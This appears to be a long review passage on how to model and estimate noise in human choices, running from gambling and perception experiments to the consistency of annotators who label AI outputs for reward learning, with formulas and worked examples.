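Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two datasets of human judgments about AI. In PRISM, people rated AI systems' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Both datasets used scales of about 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings of similar material by the same annotator as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

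By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent, but only 65 of those involved the same response. Most of the others involved different responses to the same prompt, which an annotator may have good reason to rate differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues also required the responses to come from the same AI model, 44 cases remained. In one of them, an annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

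These 44 cases show that people can contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do, because Ghafouri and colleagues analysed only repeated ratings that disagreed and did not report how many identical repeats agreed. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 of the cases and had made up a preference on the spot in 14. These labels depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about the content.

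PluriHarms contains no identical repeats, so they compared prompts that made the same request in different words. The share of annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points varied with the subject:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
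| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The differences on the security prompts look most like noise, because they cancel out on average. For the reactor prompts, annotators on average found one wording more harmful, so some of the inconsistency is a systematic effect of the wording, which a lower β would not describe. The figure for Goldman Sachs may be low partly because two ratings near zero, at the end of the scale, can't be far apart.

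To compare annotators with each other, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings.

Each theme needed at least five prompts. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly, and a ratio of 1 means the theme makes no difference to the ratings.

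The ratio of the variance in an annotator's ratings within a theme to their overall variance is a poor measure of β. It compares ratings of different prompts, which may deserve different ratings, and noise increases both variances. Suppose an annotator's considered ratings have a variance of 400 within a theme and 800 overall, giving a ratio of 0.5. Adding random errors with a variance of 400 raises the ratio only to 800/1,200, or 0.67. An annotator who made no random errors would have a ratio of 1 if they thought that harm varies as much within themes as between them.

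### What filtering does to the labels

Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Random error might explain the gap, just as it made noisy Danes look cautious. Random ratings average about 50, so a noisy annotator will look lenient if most prompts deserve more than that. But the 14 prompts whose averages the paper reports have a mean of about 55. If these are typical, even someone who answered entirely at random would be only 5 points too lenient on average.

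The ratio itself may contribute to the difference. An annotator who rates nearly everything harmful close to 100 has little room to vary within a harmful theme, but their ratings overall still vary because some prompts are harmless. Stricter annotators would then have lower ratios even if they were no more reliable than others.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated small groups by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. In their appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of annotators could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. Together these would make 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators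 changes the judgment for about one prompt in nine.

It would be useful to compare the filtered labels with labels from a random half of the annotators, because any change in who votes can flip a close decision. The flips show that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Does consistency belong to the person or the topic?

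Ghafouri and colleagues modelled 2,216 inconsistency ratios from 97 annotators and found no clear effect of age, sex, education, income, politics, religion or any of several psychological measures. Stable differences between annotators made up about 11% of the remaining variance, differences between themes 51%, and everything else 37%. They conclude that inconsistency arises from the combination of annotator and theme and is not a stable individual trait.

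This conflicts less with the Dutch and Danish results than it seems to, because background characteristics also left most of the variation in Dutch slip rates unexplained. A trait can also be stable without being related to age or schooling. For example, people with the same education can differ consistently in how carefully they read.

Several design differences could explain why age and education mattered in the gambling studies but not among annotators. The most important is the measure. The gambling studies used a slip rate, which counts random answers directly. The annotator ratio divides by each annotator's own overall variance, which removes much of the general noisiness that age or education might predict. The annotator sample was also less than a tenth the size of the others. Its margin of error for age is wide enough to include a difference of about 0.06 in the ratio between annotators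 30 years apart, or about two-thirds of the standard deviation between annotators (0.09). And if the annotators were as similar to each other as the Tilburg students were, there would have been little variation to explain.

The large share for themes is also inconclusive, because some themes may contain prompts that differ more in how harmful they are. The remaining 37% includes any tendency of particular people to be inconsistent on particular subjects, but the model cannot separate this from chance, which also contributes because a variance calculated from as few as five ratings is very imprecise.

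Better evidence would come from asking the same people the same questions again. Scheibehenne and Pachur's analysis of two sessions suggests that people's consistency on one kind of task is fairly stable over a week. But the slip rates that Wilcox estimated did not carry over to new prizes, although estimation errors could hide a real relation.

Noise clearly depends on the topic as well. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion. Someone can compare sums of money very reliably and still have no stable view about a policy remote from their daily life.

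The evidence therefore supports giving people different β values within a task, but not using a person's β from gambles to model their judgments of harm. To test how consistent people are across subjects, researchers could have the same annotators judge identical comparisons twice, a few days apart, on several subjects. If those who contradict themselves about politics also do so about computer code, consistency is largely a personal trait. This would take many annotators, because with 20 repeated comparisons per person, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

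## How noise changes with stakes and tasks

If β is a fixed property of a person, raising the stakes should make that person much more accurate. The log-odds of choosing the better option are β times the reward gap, so quadrupling every payoff quadruples the log-odds. Someone who picks the better option 75% of the time, at odds of 3 to 1, should then pick it 99% of the time, at odds of 81 to 1. An accuracy of 60% should rise to 84%. Effects of that size are easy to detect, so changing the payoffs is a good way to test whether a β measured at one level of payment holds at another.

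### Games with payoffs four times as large

McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, ran this test with 96 people, who played each game 50 times. In each game, two players each chose between two actions, and neither could do well by being predictable. In the model, both players follow the logit rule, and each responds to how often the other actually takes each action.

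In one such game, player 1 earns 9 if both players choose left and 1 if both choose right, while player 2 earns 1 whenever their choices differ. If neither player made errors, player 1 would choose left half the time and player 2 would choose left 10% of the time. With a β of 5.38 per unit of payoff, player 1 chooses left 69% of the time because of the large prize. Quadrupling all payoffs while keeping β the same should lower that figure to 55%.

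Real players responded much less to the size of the payoffs than the logit model predicted. None of the four payoff effects it predicted was statistically significant. The estimate of β fell from 5.38 at the base payoffs to 1.97 when both players' payoffs were four times as large. With a β of 1.97, player 1 in the example chooses left 63% of the time instead of 55%.

When the payoffs quadrupled, the estimated β fell from 5.38 to 1.97. Accuracy depends on the product of β and the payoffs, which rose by 46%, from 5.38 to 4 × 1.97 = 7.88 relative to the base payoffs. With a fixed β, it would have risen by 300%. If the scale of the payoffs had made no difference, β would have fallen to a quarter of 5.38, or 1.35. The estimate of 1.97 is much closer to 1.35 than to 5.38.

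Part of the fall in β may come from fitting a single β to people whose own values differ. That pooled β falls as reward differences grow, even when nobody's own β changes. McKelvey and colleagues found that a model in which players differ fits the games significantly better.

### When extra pay buys accuracy

In the line-length experiment, Duffy and Smith paid twice as much per pixel for half of the choices. If β per dollar were fixed, accuracy on a pair that people got right 75% of the time at the lower rate would have risen to 90% at the higher one. Instead, accuracy changed by −0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +1.0.

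β per dollar therefore roughly halved. For lines of 160 and 150 pixels, the earlier estimate of 0.21 per pixel amounts to 4.2 per dollar when each pixel earns 5 cents, and 2.1 per dollar when it earns 10 cents.

People did try slightly harder for more money. They revealed a line about 0.17 more times per pair and took less than 2% longer, though this difference seemed to fade over the session. Duffy and Smith say it is unclear whether the payments were too small to matter or whether effort does not help much in judging lines. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because effort increased so little.

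In other tasks, people have been more accurate when they could earn more. Duffy and Smith describe three experiments with this result, by Dean and Neligh, by Dewan and Neligh, and by Caplin and colleagues, in which people judged dots or geometric shapes. People could count the items if they were willing to spend the time. But in an experiment by Bhui with moving dots, which disappeared too quickly to count, accuracy hardly changed with pay.

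### Precision at a price

Economists have a theory called rational inattention for tasks like counting dots. It assumes that people can learn which option is better but that learning takes time or effort, so they stop when more precision is no longer worth the extra time or effort.

Suppose a person knows that one of two options is better by d, but has no idea which one. Let p be the chance of picking the right one. The amount of information needed to reach that accuracy is

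I = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero for a pure guess and about 0.69 for certainty. The person chooses p to maximise

pd − cost(I).

Raising p slightly brings in d times the increase, and requires ln(p/(1 − p)) times the increase in extra information. If m is the cost of one more unit of information, the best p satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = d/m.

This is the logit rule with β = 1/m, and Matějka and McKay published a general version of the result in 2015. On this account, β depends on how hard it is to get information in a particular task, so the same person can have a higher β in tasks where checking is easier.

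How β responds to stakes depends on how m, the effort needed to gain one more unit of information, changes as people learn more. If m is constant, β is too, and quadrupling the stakes raises accuracy from 75% to 99%, as in the original test. If the first facts are easy to find and later ones are harder, so that m has doubled by the time the person stops, β halves and the same increase in stakes raises accuracy only to 90%. If no effort can produce more information, accuracy stays at 75% and β falls to a quarter of its original value. Results from the payoff games and the line experiment both fit a steeply rising m better than a constant one.

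### Amounts perceived by their ratio

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) proposes a different explanation, which does not involve effort. It suggests that people judge sums of money by ratio, roughly as they judge the number of dots in a cloud. Telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. In this account, people can read the figure $34.13 correctly but often decide with only an approximate sense of how much it is.

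In their model, a sum of money produces a mental impression equal to its logarithm plus a normal error with standard deviation ν. Take a choice between a sure amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability q and otherwise nothing. Because impressions are unreliable, the person shades each one towards the amounts that are usual in that setting. The best estimate of a sum is then proportional to exp(b × impression), where

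b = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

and σ is the spread of the logarithms of the usual amounts. The person takes the gamble when q times the estimated prize exceeds the estimated sure amount. Taking logarithms, this happens when the impression of X exceeds the impression of C by more than ln(1/q)/b. The gap between the two impressions is normal, with a mean of ln(X/C) and a standard deviation of √2 ν, so

P(gamble) = Φ((ln(X/C) − ln(1/q)/b) / (√2 ν)).

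The amounts appear only as the ratio X/C, so multiplying both by four changes nothing. An extra dollar matters a quarter as much when the prize is $80 as when it is $20, so β per dollar is inversely proportional to the stakes.

Khaw and colleagues tested this on 20 Columbia students, who each made several hundred choices. The sure amount, C, ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58% chance of winning X, which was between one and four times C. They avoided round figures to discourage exact arithmetic. The curves showing how often students chose the gamble at each ratio X/C were nearly the same for all six sure amounts, although the one for $31.40 was somewhat out of line. If β per dollar were fixed, choices would have depended more than five times as sharply on X/C at the highest sure amount as at the lowest.

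A single curve for all amounts also predicted well when Khaw and colleagues set aside a quarter of the data and fitted the curve to the rest. With the students pooled, its log-likelihood was −940, against −938 for six separate curves. When they fitted each student individually, the single curve scored −678 and the separate curves −2,215, because the separate curves had so many parameters that they overfitted the few choices behind each one.

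The model leaves out comparisons that people can work out exactly, such as choosing between a guaranteed $20 and a guaranteed $22. Hardly anyone would get these wrong, as with the identical laundry schedules.

How noisy a choice is also depends on the other questions people are asked. Khaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Frydman and Jin in which people chose between gambles more consistently when the payoffs covered a narrower range. This matches the experiments with tones that motivated Wilcox's contextual utility model.

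The effect of stakes can also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) had 28 people name the most they would pay for a gamble instead of choosing between it and a fixed sum. Attitudes to risk changed with the size of the prize in this format. For gambles that could win money, people named a steadily smaller share of the average payout as the prize grew. In contrast, two other research groups had confirmed that choices between a gamble and a fixed sum depend mainly on the ratio of the prize to the fixed sum.

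The same kind of noise can explain both findings, because a person naming a price has to compare the gamble with a range of possible prices, each of which they also perceive imprecisely. A noise estimate from ratings or stated prices may therefore not hold when the same people compare options directly.

### Less noise or more caution?

Imprecision of this kind also makes people look risk-averse, even when they only want to earn as much as possible on average. When b is 0.9, a person requires a prize of $2.16 instead of $2 for every dollar staked on a coin flip. A larger ν lowers b and raises the required prize further. Anything that changes how noisy people are could therefore change how cautious they seem, so studies of stakes have to separate noise from risk aversion.

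The best-known such study is Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Participants made ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safer gamble four times. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, raising the top prize to as much as $346.50.

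| Multiple used for the high prizes | Safe choices, low real prizes | Safe choices, high hypothetical prizes | Safe choices, high real prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People seem to become more cautious when large sums are really at stake, but fewer slips can produce the same pattern. Slips pull the number of safe choices towards five, as in the Danish lists, so someone who would make seven safe choices without slips averages 6.2 with a slip rate of 40%. If high stakes make this person careful enough to stop slipping, the average rises to seven, and an investigator who ignores noise will mistake the rise for growing caution. Holt and Laury recognised this problem and wrote that a model of noise was essential for ruling it out.

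Slips alone cannot explain their results. If the average had risen from 5.3 to 7.2 only because slips disappeared, the slip rate at low stakes would have been about 86%, and more than 40% of people would have taken a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85 in the last row. Only two people in the whole experiment chose the smaller sum there, both when the prizes were hypothetical.

To allow for other kinds of noise, Holt and Laury used a version of Luce's ratio rule,

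P(safe) = U(safe)^(1/μ) / (U(safe)^(1/μ) + U(risky)^(1/μ)),

where U is the average utility of each gamble and μ is the noise. The log-odds are ln(U(safe)/U(risky)) divided by μ, so 1/μ does the job of β but applies to the ratio of utilities. A single μ of 0.134, combined with a utility function in which relative risk aversion rises with the amount of money, fitted the choices at all four levels of stakes quite closely.

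This is good evidence that people became more cautious, but weaker evidence that their noise stayed the same. The ratio rule assumes that multiplying all utilities by a constant leaves accuracy unchanged, and Holt and Laury did not estimate μ separately for each level of stakes. Under the ordinary logit rule with a fixed β, larger prizes would have reduced the predicted errors, so the fitted risk aversion would have had to change.

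The raw choices suggest that noise changes only a little as stakes rise. In the first low-stakes list, 28 of 212 people (13.2%) went back to the safer gamble after switching to the riskier one. In the final low-stakes list, 14 did (6.6%). The share was about 5.5% when the prizes were 50 or 90 times as large. Practice with the list seems to have reduced reversals more than the higher stakes did.

In the original design, participants always saw the large real prizes after the small ones, so the effect of prize size was mixed with the effect of order. Holt and Laury fixed this in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* (2005) by giving each person a single list at one level of payment. With real money, participants made 5.7 safe choices on average at the base prizes and 6.7 at 20 times those prizes. With hypothetical money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7.

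These results do not fit the prediction that only ratios matter, which held well in Khaw and colleagues' experiment. The amounts may explain the difference. The sure payments in that experiment varied by a factor of less than six and stayed below $32, and Khaw and colleagues' model applies only to sums that are small relative to a person's wealth. A student who stands to win or lose $300 may have good reason to be careful.

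### The same people on easy and hard questions

The difficulty of a question can affect noise more than the money at stake. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) analysed 55 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble by each of 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. Thirty choices came from lists like Holt and Laury's, where the probabilities change in regular steps and the first and last rows are easy. The other 25 came from similar-looking lists that have no such easy rows and where both the average payoff and the risk change from row to row.

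In their model, a student either makes enough effort to choose the preferred gamble or picks at random. With E as the probability of sufficient effort,

P(risky) = E × Φ((ρ* − ρ)/v) + (1 − E)/2,

where ρ and ρ* are again typical and break-even risk aversion, and v is how much the student's taste fluctuates. This is the random preference model with a slip rate of 1 − E. The new element is that the slip rate depends on the question:

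E = Φ(a₀ + a₁ × stakes − a₂ × complexity − a₃ × position in the session).

Belzil and Jagelka estimated these quantities separately for each student. Moving from the harder design to the simpler one made the median student 30% more likely to make enough effort. Raising the stakes by one standard deviation made this 7% more likely, and raising fatigue, measured by the number of earlier questions, by one standard deviation made it 2% less likely. Stakes and fatigue mattered only in the harder design, because the median student almost always made enough effort in the simpler one.

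| | Simpler lists | Harder lists |
|---|---|---|
| Students who reversed a choice within a list | just over 10% | about 67% |
| Chance of sufficient effort, median student | nearly 100% | about 60% |
| Median risk aversion if the model ignores effort | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Median risk aversion if the model includes effort | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Ignoring effort overestimates the median student's risk aversion by about 50% on the harder lists. The median student should take the riskier gamble in most of these questions, so most mistakes are safe choices that look like risk aversion. Andersson and colleagues described the same effect in the Danish data.

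The fluctuation in taste, v, was tiny for the median student and had a similar distribution in both designs. Belzil and Jagelka conclude that this fluctuation depends on the person, while slips depend on the task. This is plausible, but the rows of each list differ by fairly large steps, so small fluctuations would rarely change an answer and the choices reveal little about them. The model also fits six parameters to each student's 55 answers, and individual slip rates were unstable in Wilcox's simulations, so the medians deserve more trust than the estimates for particular students.

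"Effort" is also an interpretation. The students used pen and paper, and the model infers effort only from the pattern of inconsistent answers. A student who tries hard but misunderstands a question would look the same as one who doesn't bother, yet higher pay could help only the student who doesn't bother.

The study also doesn't repeat the test in the payoff games. Belzil and Jagelka measured stakes as the percentage difference between the average payoffs of the two gambles, so multiplying every prize by four would not change their measure. Their 7% effect means that students answered more carefully when one gamble was clearly better on average. It doesn't show what would happen if all the prizes were larger.

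### Carrying an estimate to a new task

Suppose an investigator measures a β of 2 per dollar on choices between options that differ by about $1, where people are right 88% of the time, and wants to predict choices where all amounts are four times as large. If β is fixed, people should make about one error in 3,000 choices at a difference of $4. If only ratios matter, β falls to 0.5 per dollar and people still make about one error in eight. The payoff games came closer to the second prediction and the line experiment matched it, so anyone applying a measured β to higher stakes should at least try both values. The fixed β may be more accurate for tasks where people can check or count.

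Converting β for the stakes will not correct for a change in difficulty. Belzil and Jagelka tested this with five more questions, in which the same students chose among six gambles instead of two. Students who had seemed to make less effort on the harder pairs also chose less consistently on these questions, with a correlation of −0.21 between effort and inconsistency. This suggests that a personal tendency carries over, but it explains only about 4% of the variation between students.

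Belzil and Jagelka also used the earlier estimates to predict how far slips would distort each student's apparent risk aversion on the new questions. They predicted the direction correctly, but when they averaged the five questions, the actual distortion grew by 1.6 units for every unit predicted. They had expected an underestimate, because choosing among six gambles is harder than choosing between two. For the same reason, a slip rate measured on short, simple answers would probably be too low for long, technical ones.

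Noise can also change within a single session. In the line experiment, accuracy fell by about 0.03 percentage points per trial, or 3.6 points over 120 trials. Participants also got faster, so they may have been bored or less careful rather than tired. The higher payment rate did not noticeably slow the decline. This effect and the 2% effect among the Canadian students are both small, but neither experiment lasted as long as a working day.

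For people who compare AI outputs, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the larger danger is a change in what annotators prefer. They write the logit rule with rewards that depend on the annotator's state s, such as calm or distressed:

P(A over B in state s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, s) − r(B, s)))).

A reward model trained on the pooled answers learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in which people worked.

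If tiredness only lowers β, it does limited harm. The pooled estimate of β is then too low for a fresh annotator, but annotators still choose the better answer more often than the worse one.

A shift in annotators' preferences can reverse which answer wins overall. Suppose annotators choose an accurate answer over a reassuring one 70% of the time when calm but only 40% of the time after hours of distressing material. If they give 70% of their labels after such exposure, the accurate answer wins only 49% of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 49% estimate more precise but would not correct it. Checking agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem either if they all work under the same strain.

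Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured such a shift. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and much less from people who rank ordinary answers. The two groups may overlap, since workers can move between these tasks. Public datasets often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or what an annotator saw earlier.

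An investigator could measure how labels change over a shift by repeating a small set of comparisons at random points, including some where one answer is plainly better. More errors on these plain cases late in the shift would indicate slips. If annotators still get the plain cases right, but most of them drift in the same direction on other choices, such as between an accurate answer and a soothing one, their preferences have changed, and lowering β for the late labels would not correct for this.

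## Estimating noise among the people who label AI outputs

The difference in quality between two summaries of an article can't be measured objectively, as a difference in dollars or pixels can. An investigator therefore can't count annotators' errors the way one can in a calibration task, and has to estimate β and the rewards from the same labels. How well this works depends on whether the developer recorded each annotator's identity and self-reported background, had several people judge the same pair of answers, and collected numerical ratings.

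### One β for everyone

Researchers usually pool all the labels and set β to 1, which requires only the comparisons. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three influential RLHF projects did this even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

If everyone had the same values and all comparisons were equally hard, those rates would mean that people pick the better answer 75% to 87% of the time. But we would see the same rates if nobody made mistakes and 13% to 25% of people firmly preferred the other answer.

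Pooling people's choices is a problem even when they differ only in β. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single logit rule can reproduce the choices of a mixed population. This is why the pooled β in the earlier two-person example changed with the size of the reward gap.

### A separate β for each annotator

*Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) gives each annotator their own β in the logit rule and assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. It estimates the rewards and the βs together, without a calibration task. Choices reveal only the ratios between people's βs, so the investigator has to fix the unit, for example by setting one annotator's β to 1.

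Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fit a closely related model by alternating between two steps. While β is fixed, each label moves the estimated reward gap in proportion to

β × (observed choice − predicted probability),

where the observed choice is 1 or 0. An equally surprising answer therefore counts four times as much from someone with a β of 2 as from someone with a β of 0.5. While the rewards are fixed, estimating β works as in the example with 120 choices, with estimated reward gaps in place of known ones. Neither step can get stuck at a false optimum, but the combined problem is harder, and the proof that the procedure converges requires a starting point close to the truth.

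This approach needs annotator identities and many labels per person. Liu, Lu and Sun obtained 42,306 comparisons from the roughly 1,500 annotators in PRISM, or about 28 each. Even if the rewards were known and every pair had the ideal difficulty for estimating β, the standard error from 28 choices would be 28% of β. With so few labels, it makes sense to shrink each person's estimate towards the group's, as in hierarchical estimation.

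Yamagata and colleagues tested joint estimation with several trainers advising an agent on its actions. They report that joint estimation performed better than assuming all the trainers were equally consistent.

### Correcting how people use a rating scale

Some datasets contain ratings instead of choices, and people use rating scales differently. One annotator might give an ordinary answer 80 out of 100, while another gives it 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this with the model

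rating = aⱼ × r + bⱼ + error,

where r is the score from a shared reward model, aⱼ is how far annotator j's ratings move when the score rises by one unit, and bⱼ is the annotator's baseline. Raj's symbol for the baseline is β, but it has nothing to do with consistency.

The method first trains one reward model on everyone's preferences. Without changing that model, it then fits a line to each annotator's ratings and shrinks the slope and baseline. Raj applied this to 1,394 PRISM annotators with at least six ratings each and measured how well it predicted ratings left out of the fit.

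| Adjustment to the reward model's scores | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| Same line for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate line for each annotator | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

The full method reduced the error by 8.6% on PRISM and 9.7% on the PluriHarms harm ratings, compared with using the same line for everyone. Most of the improvement on PRISM came from fitting people separately, and shrinkage added only 0.4 points. Raj found that much of the gain remained after shuffling the reward scores, so it came largely from learning who gives high ratings in general.

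The correction almost never changes which of two answers an annotator should prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order and only one of the 1,394 annotators had a negative slope. The reward model therefore picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs both with and without the individual corrections. Better-calibrated ratings help only when the size of a reward difference matters.

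The slope aⱼ is not a measure of consistency either. Suppose the errors in j's ratings are normal with a standard deviation of vⱼ. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2 vⱼ, and the baseline cancels:

P(j rates A above B) = Φ(aⱼ(r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 vⱼ)).

This is the probit rule with a β of aⱼ/(√2 vⱼ). An annotator with a slope of 20 and errors of 20 points is as consistent as one with a slope of 10 and errors of 10 points, who uses a narrower part of the scale. With a reward gap of 1, both rate the better answer higher 76% of the time. Raj's formulas use a single error size for all annotators, but one could also estimate vⱼ from the same data to get a β for each annotator.

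### Weighting labels by reliability

When several people label the same comparison, researchers can estimate each person's reliability from how well their labels agree. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method RGPO. They assume that each comparison has a hidden true answer (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and that each annotator has a fixed probability of giving each label for each true answer.

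The algorithm uses the current estimates of annotators' reliability to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be the true one. It then re-estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. An annotator's final score, qⱼ, is their average accuracy over the three possible true answers.

Suppose three annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A and two who are right 90% of the time choose B. If we ignore ties and start from even odds, the votes for A multiply the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, and the votes for B multiply the odds of B by (0.9/0.1)², or 81. B therefore has a 96% probability of being the right answer, even though most of the annotators chose A.

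RGPO then decides how much each comparison should count in training. It adds up the reliability scores on each side, converts them to shares P and 1 − P, and calculates

agreement = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

weight = ½(tanh(agreement/λ) + 1),

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises. Agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. In the example, the scores add up to 1.8 on both sides, so the comparison gets the lowest possible weight even though the algorithm is 96% sure of the answer. The lowest weight is also fairly high, at one half, so a unanimous comparison never counts more than twice as much as an evenly split one.

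Huang and colleagues apply these weights to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and report better results than with standard training. A simpler alternative would be to keep all five votes. A 3-to-2 vote then implies a reward gap for which β times the gap equals ln(3/2), or about 0.41. With a single label for the winner, by contrast, a larger gap always fits better, whatever the label's weight. A lower weight therefore slows the learning but doesn't train the model to score the answers as close.

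The reliability scores also differ from β because the model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on close and lopsided comparisons, whereas the logit rule predicts more errors on close ones. Huang and colleagues argue that their scores do not penalise people who received ambiguous comparisons, but this seems doubtful because the model has no term for difficulty. If people typically judge one annotator's pairs correctly 60% of the time and another's 95% of the time, the two annotators' scores will differ even if they have the same β.

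### When β depends on background or topic

Liu, Lu and Sun make β a function of what annotators say about themselves. Each characteristic, such as being aged 55 to 64 or working full-time, adds to or subtracts from β. To fix the scale of β, they set the coefficient of one characteristic to 1. This works only if that characteristic raises β. If it lowers β, the best fit reverses the sign of every reward.

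In PRISM, they estimated 38 coefficients together with a reward based on 2,048 features of each answer. Compared with the reference group, β was higher by 0.19 for annotators aged 35 to 44, 0.25 for those aged 45 to 54 and 0.28 for those aged 55 to 64. It was 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly, and only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English.

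The effect of age is the opposite of what the Dutch and Danish gambling experiments found, and the analysis of PluriHarms found no clear effect. One explanation is that β here measures how well a shared reward predicts a group's choices. Older annotators may judge more carefully, or their tastes may be closer to the average. The confidence intervals look too narrow (0.277 to 0.289 for the oldest group listed), because the method treats all comparisons as independent even though each annotator supplied many of them and age varies only between annotators.

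Knowing labelers' backgrounds is a poor substitute for knowing which labeler gave each label. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained differences in labelers' slopes and baselines. Only gender had a reliable effect, which was related to the baseline and explained 1.8% of the variation.

Liu, Lu and Sun's test on language models uses best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Picking the answer whose lowest plausible reward was highest, instead of the one with the highest estimated reward, gave better results in 17 of 20 comparisons, as judged by another reward model. Both methods used the same reward model, in which β varies, so the test shows the value of accounting for uncertainty in the reward estimates. The paper does not measure the gain from letting β vary.

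An annotator's consistency can also depend on the subject. A programmer, for example, may judge code reliably and poetry almost at random. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each annotator a separate β for each category of question. It treats these βs as known and, according to the RLHF survey by Liu and colleagues, uses D-optimal design to choose questions and annotators together. With 100 annotators and 10 categories, there are 1,000 βs. Estimating them all to within 10% beforehand would take about 230,000 comparisons in total, even with known rewards and ideal pairs.

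### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a noisier annotator can be more informative than a more consistent one. So a developer who knows the annotators' βs may not always learn the most by sending every question to the most consistent person available. Freedman and colleagues attribute that rule to Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022).

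Suppose we know that A is better than B and that the reward gap is either 0.5 or 3, with equal probability. Someone with a β of 10 chooses A more than 99% of the time in either case, so we learn almost nothing about the gap from their choice. Someone with a β of 1 chooses B 38% of the time if the gap is 0.5 but only 5% of the time if it is 3. If this person chooses B, the probability that the gap is 0.5 rises from 50% to 89%.

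The consistent person is more useful when we don't know which output is better. If A's reward is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than B's, someone with a β of 10 will almost always choose the better output, while someone with a β of 1 will choose it only 73% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing annotators. Before each question, a program calculates how accurate its estimate of the reward would be, on average, after hearing from each possible annotator, then asks the one whose answer would make the estimate most accurate. They tested it on simulated comparisons of restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans, with 21 simulated annotators whose βs ranged from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, the rule gave a more accurate estimate of the reward than always asking the most consistent annotator, choosing at random, or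 always asking someone with a β of 1. The program first asked highly consistent annotators, to find out which features were good, and moved to noisier ones as it began to estimate how good each feature was.

This advantage depends on people making logit errors, which become rarer as the reward gap grows. Slips are equally common at every gap, so they contain no information about its size. Real annotators also have biases, and Barnett and colleagues list the omission of bias from their model as a limitation. Seeking out noisy annotators would be unwise without evidence that their errors become rarer at larger gaps.

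Freedman and colleagues also considered the costs of asking and when to ask. In their main simulation, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Each day it can either recommend a conference or ask one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The professors have βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. The program looks several steps ahead and asks only when the answer seems likely to improve later recommendations.

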